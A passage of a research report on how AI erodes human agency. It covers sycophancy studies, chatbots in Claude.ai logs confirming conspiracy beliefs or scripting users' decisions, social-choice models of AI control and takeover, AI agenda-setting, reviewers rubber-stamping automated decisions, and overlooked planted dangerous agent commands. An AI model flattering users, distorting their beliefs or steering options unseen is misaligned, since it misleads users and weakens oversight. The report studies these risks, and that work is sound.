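An experiment with 1,500 participants suggests that such people are common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave them choices from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and in some rounds they then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter and agree with users, and it gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it.

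After advice from an agreeable AI, people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and their accuracy improved on tasks with a correct answer. If they had simply gone along with the adviser, they should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that people use the information in the advice and partly discount the flattery.

This weakens Oberman's results without overturning them. He shows that someone who uses advice to make her own plans can guarantee at least as much as someone who doesn't. His upper limits on the loss therefore still apply to her, but they overstate her loss. Whether her guarantee falls steadily as *ε* rises is an open question.

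The model also holds a person's wants and her unaided ability fixed, and it uses one number for reliance on every subject. Reliance depends on how much the messages cultivate it, not on the quality of the advice. Oberman chose this because he wanted guarantees that hold even against the worst adviser. But it means the model treats sensible reliance on an improved assistant the same as reliance produced by flattery. When assistants improve every few months, outside observers will find it hard to tell the two apart.

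Some evidence suggests that the style of the messages matters, as *η* implies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People usually preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The change came early and then persisted, which looks more like a single shift than like reliance that grows with each round. The change was also in where people wanted to get advice, and they might not follow the advice they got. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who used generative AI more often in daily life also followed its advice more closely. This could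 be because use builds reliance or because people who trust AI use it more.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer service of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. Language models classified the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so that researchers did not have to read users' private exchanges.

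Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. They looked for conversations that could push someone in one of these directions. Anthropic gives the rates for the severe cases:

- Reality distortion, about 1 in 1,300 conversations. In some of these the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.
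- Value judgment distortion, about 1 in 2,100. Here users handed over moral questions, and the chatbot might declare a partner toxic and tell the user to leave.
- Action distortion, about 1 in 6,000. Some users asked for every message to a romantic interest, complete with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and appeared to send the text as written.

Milder cases were much more common, with each kind of distortion appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Although severe cases were rare, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

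All these figures describe potential disempowerment. A doctor could disempower a patient in the same way, because she controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, but most patients come to no harm. To find actual disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, action distortion in 0.018%, and no value judgment distortion. Some users sent messages the chatbot had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

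The true rates of actual disempowerment are probably higher, since someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and tell it. But severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand, most of the severe cases it counted could be mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, which is good agreement but not enough to establish rates this low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

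The study also measures something different from Oberman's *ε*. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as disempowering in itself, nor the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars when satellite navigation serves the same purpose. Oberman's driver, who follows every turn and arrives where she wanted to go, would not count as disempowered in their study, although in his model she has lost much of her guarantee.

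The researchers examined each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, so they could not observe reliance growing. They found signs of severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, but could not tell how those users came to depend on the chatbot. Changes within conversations provide partial evidence. Where there was potential for reality distortion, it usually escalated as the exchange went on. Potential for value judgment and action distortion more often stayed level, with users coming back for one decision after another. These patterns give only limited support to the idea that each act of deference leads to more.

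Oberman's model also fits the users' behavior poorly. In its second equation, only the adviser's messages build reliance, but in the real conversations people asked for verdicts and scripts. Anthropic concludes that they gave up their judgment voluntarily and the chatbot complied. Reliance could therefore grow even if a developer removed all flattery.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot be the whole explanation. The sharpest increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the share kept rising gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or the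 kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. And as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about those, so troubling conversations make up more of the remaining rated conversations. The study does not establish a cause, and each of these explanations could be true without any individual relying on AI more than before.

### What users approve of

The same ratings are relevant to the incentive in Oberman's model. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than the average conversation. Developers use people's preferences to train AI systems, so training may reward the AI's behaviour in these conversations.

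It also casts doubt on the assumption that a cultivating message earns less approval at first. If such messages earn just as much, *c* and *γ*\* are both zero. Building dependence would then increase the adviser's total approval in any session longer than one round, and short sessions would no longer remove the incentive. If cultivating messages earn more approval at first, even training that judges one response at a time would favour them.

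The ratings alone do not show that this is happening. A conversation with potential for disempowerment does not necessarily build reliance. People who seek validation may also give high ratings whatever they hear, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues tested the training signal more directly with a preference model, which developers use during training to score responses by predicting what people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. The rate of disempowering replies did not change much with stronger selection, which suggests that the training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

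When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less inclined to use it again, though that result was statistically weak. The extra flattery therefore reduced approval, which means *c* was positive in Oberman's terms. But the conversations lasted about three minutes and dealt with economic problems, and someone going through a breakup may want something else from an adviser.

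Developers might get a better signal by asking users to rate a conversation later rather than immediately. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having made judgments or taken actions that were not their own. In cases of reality distortion, however, users who had adopted a false belief kept rating the conversation favourably, presumably because they still thought the belief was true. Later ratings would therefore miss some of the most serious cases.

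### Feeling more capable

People may also rely on AI more because it helps them, or because they feel that it does. For the Google-funded paper *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore from April to July 2025. Participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants most commonly said that using AI over time had made them better able to shape their own lives.

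Some of the gains were practical. One man photographed a broken door, learned the name of the part he needed and fixed it. The father of an autistic son learned enough to judge whether the clinicians were competent. Others said that AI helped them think clearly, understand their emotions or deal with colleagues. Some of these gains are harder to verify than a repaired door. For example, one woman credited AI with her faster promotion, but she might have been promoted just as quickly without it.

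These perceived gains often outweighed the system's errors. Rhonda, who runs a small business, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. After repeated messages that the work was nearly done, it failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do the work herself. She kept using it because she felt it had already helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. This fits Oberman's decision to make reliance independent of the quality of the advice. But people can keep using a chatbot without deferring to it. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said the chatbot could not break his trust because he had never trusted it.

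Beacock and colleagues recruited people who had made AI part of their daily routine. Their study shows that many such users feel more capable because of AI, and that they can feel this way while worrying about dependence. One participant caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself that he was "getting dumb". The study cannot show how often AI makes people feel more capable, because people whom AI had disappointed would mostly have stopped using it and would not have been in the sample.

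People with unstable lives gained the most. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, called her chatbot an adviser and a big sister. She credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of distress, such as crises and isolation, were associated with higher rates of both potential and actual disempowerment. These findings are compatible because someone with few people to turn to has the most to gain from good advice, but also the fewest people who might notice when the advice is bad.

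In Oberman's terms, Angela may be able to do far more with the adviser than before, but guarantee less if its advice changed. Her own account is good evidence about whether she can do more, but while the advice stayed good, she would have little chance to notice if she could guarantee less. Beacock and colleagues also acknowledge that feeling more capable may not bring new skills or material benefits, and may even accompany a loss of ability in the long run.

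The participants generally felt more able to run their own lives, but no more able to influence the labour market, the government or the development of AI.

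## Who sits in the deciding group and who chooses the options

A person who wants to influence a government or a labour market has to work through groups, such as parliaments, boards and committees. How much say anyone has in a group depends on whose agreement the others need and on which options the group considers, and AI could change both. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe these changes with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

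### Decisive coalitions

In this theory, a coalition is any set of participants, whether or not they have agreed to act together. A coalition is decisive for option *x* over option *y* if the group chooses *x* whenever every member of the coalition prefers *x* to *y*, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. In a five-person committee that decides by majority, a coalition of four is decisive but not minimal, because any three of its members would be enough.

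Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI can reduce people's agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in deciding because AI has taken over their roles. (Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over civilisation, whereas this kind can happen in a single office.) In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group, which changes who can form a decisive coalition. In agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who vote, even if it has no vote itself.

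Social choice theory usually takes for granted who decides and what the options are, and these pathways change both. The economist Kenneth Arrow shaped the modern field with a proof that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), his problem arises only after someone has fixed the people and the alternatives. A group's voting rule can therefore stay the same while AI changes who uses it and what they choose between.

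Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for tracking such changes over time: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. They intend the metrics to apply to many kinds of decision, so that a researcher could compare a ministry with a company.

### A committee of five

This example is the report's own, not Moon and Boudreaux's. A committee has five seats, and three votes carry any motion. Each of the ten possible sets of three members is a minimal coalition. Suppose the organisation replaces the members one by one with AI systems that can vote.

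| AI seats | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the three remaining people can still pass a motion by themselves, but only if they all agree. If an AI system takes a third seat, the two remaining people need at least one AI vote to pass anything, and the three systems can pass any motion they agree on.

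Only the composition of the minimal coalitions changes from row to row. They have three members in every row, and each seat always belongs to six of them, so tracking either number would not reveal the change.

The number of votes needed for a majority can be misleading. If the organisation keeps its five people and adds two AI seats, a majority grows from three votes to four, which might look like broader participation. But only 5 of the 35 possible four-vote majorities consist entirely of people. With five AI seats, a majority takes six votes, so the five people can no longer form one on their own. If the organisation instead removes two people without replacing them, a majority falls from three votes to two, although only people are left to decide.

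Counting seats also assumes that members vote independently, which may be wrong for AI because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Suppose the committee has two AI members that run on the same model and always vote alike. They need only one of the three people to agree with them to win a vote. If the pair and each person are equally likely to support or oppose a motion, independently of one another, the pair is on the winning side 87.5% of the time and each person 62.5%. In a committee of five independent members, each would be on the winning side about 69% of the time. Two human members who always vote together gain the same advantage, but their colleagues would probably know about the alliance.

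### An AI on the board

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has added an AI system to its board of directors. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) announced that SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model, had become an independent director "with voting rights". The fund's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI alongside seven people, including the prime minister, who chairs the board.

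If a motion needs a majority of all eight board members, it takes five votes. Of the 56 possible groups of five, 21 contain only people, so any five of the seven human directors could outvote SKAI. The government, as the fund's only shareholder, also decides who sits on the board and could presumably end the arrangement. This is AI enfranchisement, but nothing suggests that it is authority capture.

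Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, asked whether the appointment was just a publicity stunt. The vote may matter less than SKAI's other work. The system analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008 to help directors make better-informed choices. If the other directors rely on this analysis, SKAI and the people who maintain it could influence decisions even when its vote makes no difference. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio.

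### A single coalition that decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Its members can settle any question without anyone else's agreement, and no group can settle anything without all of them. If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator in Arrow's sense. They suggest monitoring how far a group is from this state, which they treat as the point of irreversibility.

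In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes an end state in which AI systems are in control and people may lack the skills to take over again. The voting rule can also be an obstacle to regaining control, because a coalition that decides everything also decides whether to change the rule. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, calls a rule self-maintaining if no other rule could replace it in a vote held under the existing one.

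But a group can have a single minimal coalition that contains no AI. A cabinet in which three ministers settle everything among themselves is one example. A jury that must reach a unanimous verdict is another, because its only minimal coalition is the whole jury. Nobody would say those jurors had lost their agency, since each of them can block a verdict.

People can also lose all control without the committee reaching the terminal state. If AI systems hold all five seats, the committee still has ten minimal coalitions, because any three members can carry a motion. The terminal state therefore measures how concentrated power is. To tell whether people have lost control, a researcher also needs to know who belongs to the coalitions.

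### How the order of votes decides the winner

An AI system doesn't need a seat to determine what a committee decides. Suppose three voters rank three options:

- The first voter prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same rankings to explain the paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Two voters out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses a majority vote to one of the others.

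Now suppose the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third:

- If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. The committee chooses C.
- If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. The committee chooses A.
- If it starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The committee chooses B.

Whichever option enters last wins. The voters have the same preferences each time, and a two-to-one majority decides each round, yet whoever sets the order can pick the result.

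Voters who see what is happening can vote tactically, but the chair can still get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. When A meets B first, voters can work out that A would go on to lose to C and that B would beat C, so the first vote is really a choice between C and B. The first voter, who likes C least, abandons A and votes for B, which wins. By the same reasoning, starting with B against C now leads to C, and starting with C against A leads to A. Each result requires a different order from the one that would produce it if nobody voted tactically.

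In all these cases, any two voters form a minimal coalition, so the committee has three minimal coalitions, all made up of humans. These coalitions stay the same when an AI system starts setting the order of votes, so researchers who used only the coalition metrics would miss this kind of agenda control. Moon and Boudreaux recommend also testing directly whether AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people deciding.

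The order has this much power only because the preferences form a circle. If people vote honestly, an option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote wins in any order. With three options and three voters whose rankings are random and independent, a circle arises in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. The problem is worse when policies differ in several ways at once, as budgets do. A theorem from the 1970s shows that a series of majority votes can then usually lead from any policy to any other.

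Leaving an option out works even when the group's preferences don't form a circle. If all three voters like A best, no order of votes will defeat it, but someone can defeat it by drafting a menu with only B and C. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called this ability to keep a matter from coming up for decision the second face of power. Omitting an option is also harder to detect than changing the order of votes, because minutes record that order but not an option nobody knew about. Boudreaux therefore considers agenda control the most subtle of the three pathways.

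### People who set agendas

People steered group decisions by controlling the agenda long before AI. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose which aircraft to keep for its members. They had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) report laboratory experiments indicating that the club's decision was not an accident. They conclude that controlling the agenda is enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they did not yet know how broad those circumstances were.

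People may not object when someone steers their group's decision. Plott and Merlob's experiments in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* showed that someone who chooses the subcommittees, chairs and voting rules can move the outcome toward their own preference while participants think the process is fair. Fischbacher and Schudy found in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* that chairs arranged the agenda in their own favour and that committee members punished them only weakly. Chairs returned other members' support more often than ordinary members did, which helps explain the weak punishment.

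An AI system that prepares options should therefore be compared with a human chair or secretary, who also has preferences and leaves things out. Somebody has to narrow the options, because no club can vote on hundreds of thousands of possible fleets. An AI system might even do this better than a person. Park points out that when an organisation struggles to think of alternatives, AI can propose ones that would otherwise take a costly search to find. Managers can also have it test the trade-offs between them as often as they like.

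AI's main effect is to let a single agenda-setter influence far more groups. Plott and Levine influenced one club's choice of fleet, but under algorithmic monoculture, where many committees rely on the same model, the same option could be left out of thousands of decisions. Users may also not know which way the model is biased, which would make its influence harder to allow for than that of a club's chair, whose preferences members can learn.

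### Summaries, shortlists and drafts

Software can control an agenda while doing ordinary office work. Suppose a recruiter receives 400 applications, has an AI system rank them and reads only the top ten. By Ashby's measure, cutting 400 candidates to ten is a selection of about 5.3 bits, and picking one from ten is about 3.3 bits. By that measure, the system has done more of the choosing than the recruiter, even though she chooses freely among the ten and the decision to hire is entirely hers.

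*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) calls the gradual form of this process procedural drift. Small changes accumulate in what information reaches the decision-maker, how the options are prepared and which signals count as good performance. The rule about who decides stays the same, but control moves to whoever manages the paperwork, because checking a polished draft against the full record takes more work than approving it.

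Niu's model for this is imperial China, where emperors held final authority but could not read everything. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors began sending urgent military business through palace eunuchs, who were faster than the regular civil service. The eunuchs started as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, so they could influence his decisions without forging anything. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in that decision.

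The Ming dynasty's founder abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to remove a rival and keep all executive power for the throne. The emperor then had more papers than one person could handle, so secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each, which made them a new group that chose the options. The emperor could write a different reply, but that meant working through the matter himself. According to an official history that Niu quotes, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

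Many AI systems that answer questions from an organisation's files do a job similar to the eunuchs'. The software turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, measures how close each document is to the question, and passes only the closest few to the language model. Suppose a government lawyer asks whether a policy is legal. An opinion that contradicts the selected documents may narrowly miss being selected because its argument is unusual. The lawyer could then check every document in the summary and have no reason to suspect that the opinion exists.

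These parallels explain how control could move, but they do not show how often it does. Niu's statistical test instead examines whether AI failures became public in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. A rise of 0.1 in a country's score for online public services, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year. Niu suggests that efficient administrations may absorb failures before outsiders notice.

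The evidence for this is thin. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A second method did somewhat better but had usable data from only six countries. The database relies largely on press reports, so a government that hides its failures looks the same in the data as one that has fewer. Niu acknowledges that better administrations may simply be safer. Even a much stronger result would not show who had chosen the options.

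### Recommendations that a system will not give

An agenda can also be narrow because an AI system is unlikely to recommend certain options, however its user describes the situation. Park uses the term "behavioural feasible set" for the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce, given how its vendor trained it. He takes the system's answers to a neutrally worded question as a baseline and assumes that training limits how far the answers can move from it. He measures this distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

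Suppose a system chooses between two options and picks the more cautious one with probability *p* when the wording is neutral. To make it favour the other option, a user has to move its answers by more than

½ · ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*)))

The required distance is zero when *p* is 0.5, about 0.51 when *p* is 0.90 and about 1.61 when *p* is 0.99. It rises more steeply as a system gets closer to always giving the same answer. If the distance exceeds what the vendor's training allows, no rewording will be enough.

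Customers cannot see that limit, so Park tested for it indirectly with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. Park put each dilemma to the models neutrally and then with added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis, collecting 50 answers each time. He counted a reversal when pressure shifted the majority from the cautious option to the other one.

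The clearest result comes from two versions of a small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Pressure reversed the model's recommendation in 20 of 30 cases before Meta trained it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and in 5 of 57 cases afterwards. The totals differ because Park counted only dilemmas in which the model favoured the cautious option at first. Among small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. Neither reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed 78% of the time and Claude 11%, so a company's choice of vendor partly determines the trade-offs on which its AI adviser's recommendations will change under pressure.

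Training also changed whose interests came first. Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups with a stake in a company's decision. The untrained version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. The trained version put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. Its weights were about as unequal overall as before, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another. A company that adopts either version without testing it will not know which groups the model favors.

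A system that resists pressure may be giving good advice. The threat of bankruptcy is a poor reason to keep selling food that may soon be unsafe, and many boards would want an adviser that holds firm. Park's prompts applied pressure in a sentence or two and gave little evidence that might justify changing course. The models were also small, and larger or newer ones may respond differently. The Llama comparison shows that training narrowed the system's recommendations, but not that it ruled out any that a sensible manager would have wanted.

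Park also gave the models both options, so he measured which one they favoured, not whether they would have left one out. If the same system listed the options, it might omit one that it almost never recommends. Testing this would require asking the system to list options and comparing its list with lists that people had drawn up independently.

Some organisations may welcome a narrow adviser. Park suggests that managers who disagree about safety and speed, for example, can avoid a quarrel by handing the decision to a system that will back only one side. They would then tend to delegate the decisions where the vendor's limits matter most. If this conjecture is right, a count of the tasks a company delegates would understate how much authority it had given away.

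### Influence without a vote

A coalition either can or cannot settle a matter, so counting coalitions does not measure degrees of influence. In the farming trial, only the analyst had the right to choose the methods, so the only minimal coalition was one person and no AI. A coalition count would therefore have shown complete human control, yet Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's lean moved those choices by 72 percentage points.

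Only the coin flips made that influence visible, and few organisations would let a coin decide what their advisers recommend. Actual coalitions are also hard to observe. A company's rules show who could win a vote, but not whether three of the directors always follow the finance chief. Voting records help only when people disagree. If a board has passed its last hundred motions unanimously, that could be the result of a board of equals, a dominant chairman or a software supplier whose proposals nobody questions.

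RAND's Boudreaux suggests watching more accessible signs, such as how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the system handles. He puts more weight on trends than on any single figure, because the danger comes from the combined effect of many decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible. But a trend can have several explanations. If overrides become rarer, people may have stopped checking, or the advice may have improved. The system may also have started drafting the options, so that people always find an acceptable one and have nothing to override.

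An organisation can find out which options are missing from a list only if somebody has thought about the problem without it. Boudreaux says that AI has in many ways increased his agency, since he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to build. But he writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

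## Approving more decisions than a person can examine

Someone who must approve a hundred recommendations a day has very little time to think each problem through before asking an AI model. In Aghion and Tirole's economic model, the adviser effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the chance that the person in charge learns the facts and *e* is the chance that the adviser does.

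Suppose a loan officer fully understands 80% of her files, and her software finds the answer in half of them. The software then decides (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10 of the cases. If she fully understands only 20% of the files and the software finds the answer in 95%, its share rises to (1 − 0.2) × 0.95 = 0.76, although her job description is the same. Most of the increase comes from the fall in her own understanding, which alone would have raised the share from 0.10 to 0.40. Better software alone would have raised it to 0.19.

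Better software also leads a sensible officer to check less, even if her workload stays the same, because she gains less by checking. If she approves whatever arrives without learning the facts, she can expect *αeB*, where *α* is again the match between her interests and the adviser's. If she learns the facts, she gets her favourite project, worth *B*, so checking is worth (1 − *αe*)*B*. If *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.9, the value of checking falls from 55 to 14.5 as the software improves and *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

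Aghion and Tirole find that firms do best to give a manager more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because people who expect less interference show more initiative. A manager overloaded with software's decisions loses control without gaining that initiative. Urgency also weakens a manager's control in their model, because the sooner a project will become obsolete, the less time she spends investigating it before she approves it.

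### Minutes per case

The time available for each case is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of cases. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, an officer with a seven-hour day can examine 21 files. That is about 80% of 26 files and 20% of 105, which are the two values of *E* used above. She could instead spend four minutes on each of the 105 files, but then she might not learn the facts about any of them.

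Checking all 105 properly would take five officers. The bank probably bought the software to avoid paying them, which makes the shortage of review time part of the business case.

In an extreme example from health insurance, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care, but patients may still get the bill for tests they have already had.

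### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used nothing that would now be called AI. The government took the income that a welfare recipient's employers had reported to the tax office, averaged it over the fortnights it covered, and compared the average with what the person had declared. If the average was too high for the benefit paid, the system recorded a debt.

The law, however, tied benefits to what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then claims benefits for the next six months while out of work. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$500 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income.

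barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces the overview from the royal commission that investigated the scheme. Under the old system, staff examined the roughly 20,000 most suspicious mismatches each year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, demanded details from the employer. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. The initial plan covered 866,857 mismatches, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace.

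The department did not intend to examine every case, since the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and instructed compliance officers to send people online. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that front-line staff normally act as a control, because they can adapt to a customer's situation and use common sense where the rules fall short. Robodebt removed most of the people who might have noticed that a debt made no sense.

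The burden of proof moved to the recipients, who had to disprove debts going back as long as five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. If they didn't reply, the system averaged their income. Nobody warned them that it could also do so if they logged on and confirmed the annual figure. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

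The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

Some of the faults were in the software, which sometimes deleted income that people had declared and counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Proper testing might have caught these faults, but even flawless software would have produced unlawful debts, because officials had made averaging its rule. Officials also chose to put the onus on recipients and to add a 10% penalty. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change.

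IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that removing the human element from Robodebt "was a key factor in the harm it did". The commission is right about the scale of the harm, but the department also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff relied on the same income data to raise a debt when nobody responded. Unless people are free to question a bad rule, they do less damage than software mainly because they apply it more slowly.

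Several tribunal members did question it, and set debts aside because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging incomes. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Two Federal Court cases forced a change. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, and refunds followed the next year.

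It took longer to establish how much officials had known. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge approved a A$112 million settlement and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. After the royal commission found new evidence, the 2026 judgment approved a further A$475 million in compensation and said that the lack of a legal basis "certainly became clear by 2017". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people the royal commission referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that one of the two had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission.

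Real authority over individual debts had therefore passed to a formula. Officials still had it over the scheme as a whole, since they could have stopped the scheme at any time, but for years they chose not to.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used software closer to modern AI. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. A civil servant reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no explanation of the score. The reviewer could look for faults in a family's papers but couldn't judge whether the model had a good reason to pick that family.

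The score determined whom the tax office investigated, but officials decided what those people owed. They often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a small error or a missing document. Parents had to justify what they had claimed, and many faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, objected that someone who could not justify €10 might have to repay €10,000. He said that the law did not require this and that the courts had rubber-stamped it without being obliged to.

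Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) summarises a later parliamentary inquiry, which found that the government had acted illegally and treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

The all-or-nothing repayments ended in 2019, when the tax office moved to proportionate ones and the country's highest administrative court stopped supporting the old approach. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry published its findings as the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*. The Venice Commission (2021), which advises European states on constitutional law, called the failings serious and systemic and found them in every branch of government. It was right to add that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work, though they worked too late for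 many of the families.

The score and the repayment rule caused different harms. Even with a perfectly fair score, the repayment rule would have ruined some parents over a missing receipt. Under a proportionate rule, a parent who could not justify €10 would have owed about €10, though the biased score would still have been discriminatory. Officials were partly responsible for that bias because they allowed nationality into the assessment of risk. In May 2026, NL Times (2026) reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

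### Approving an AI agent's actions

Programmers who work with AI agents can get more approval requests in a day than a benefits officer gets in a week. Claude Code, the agent in the farming trial, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

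A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking, because a careful reviewer will approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 are harmless. Measuring attention requires planting a request that a careful reviewer would refuse. Anthropic did this through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers, who each worked on a coding task while approving an AI agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

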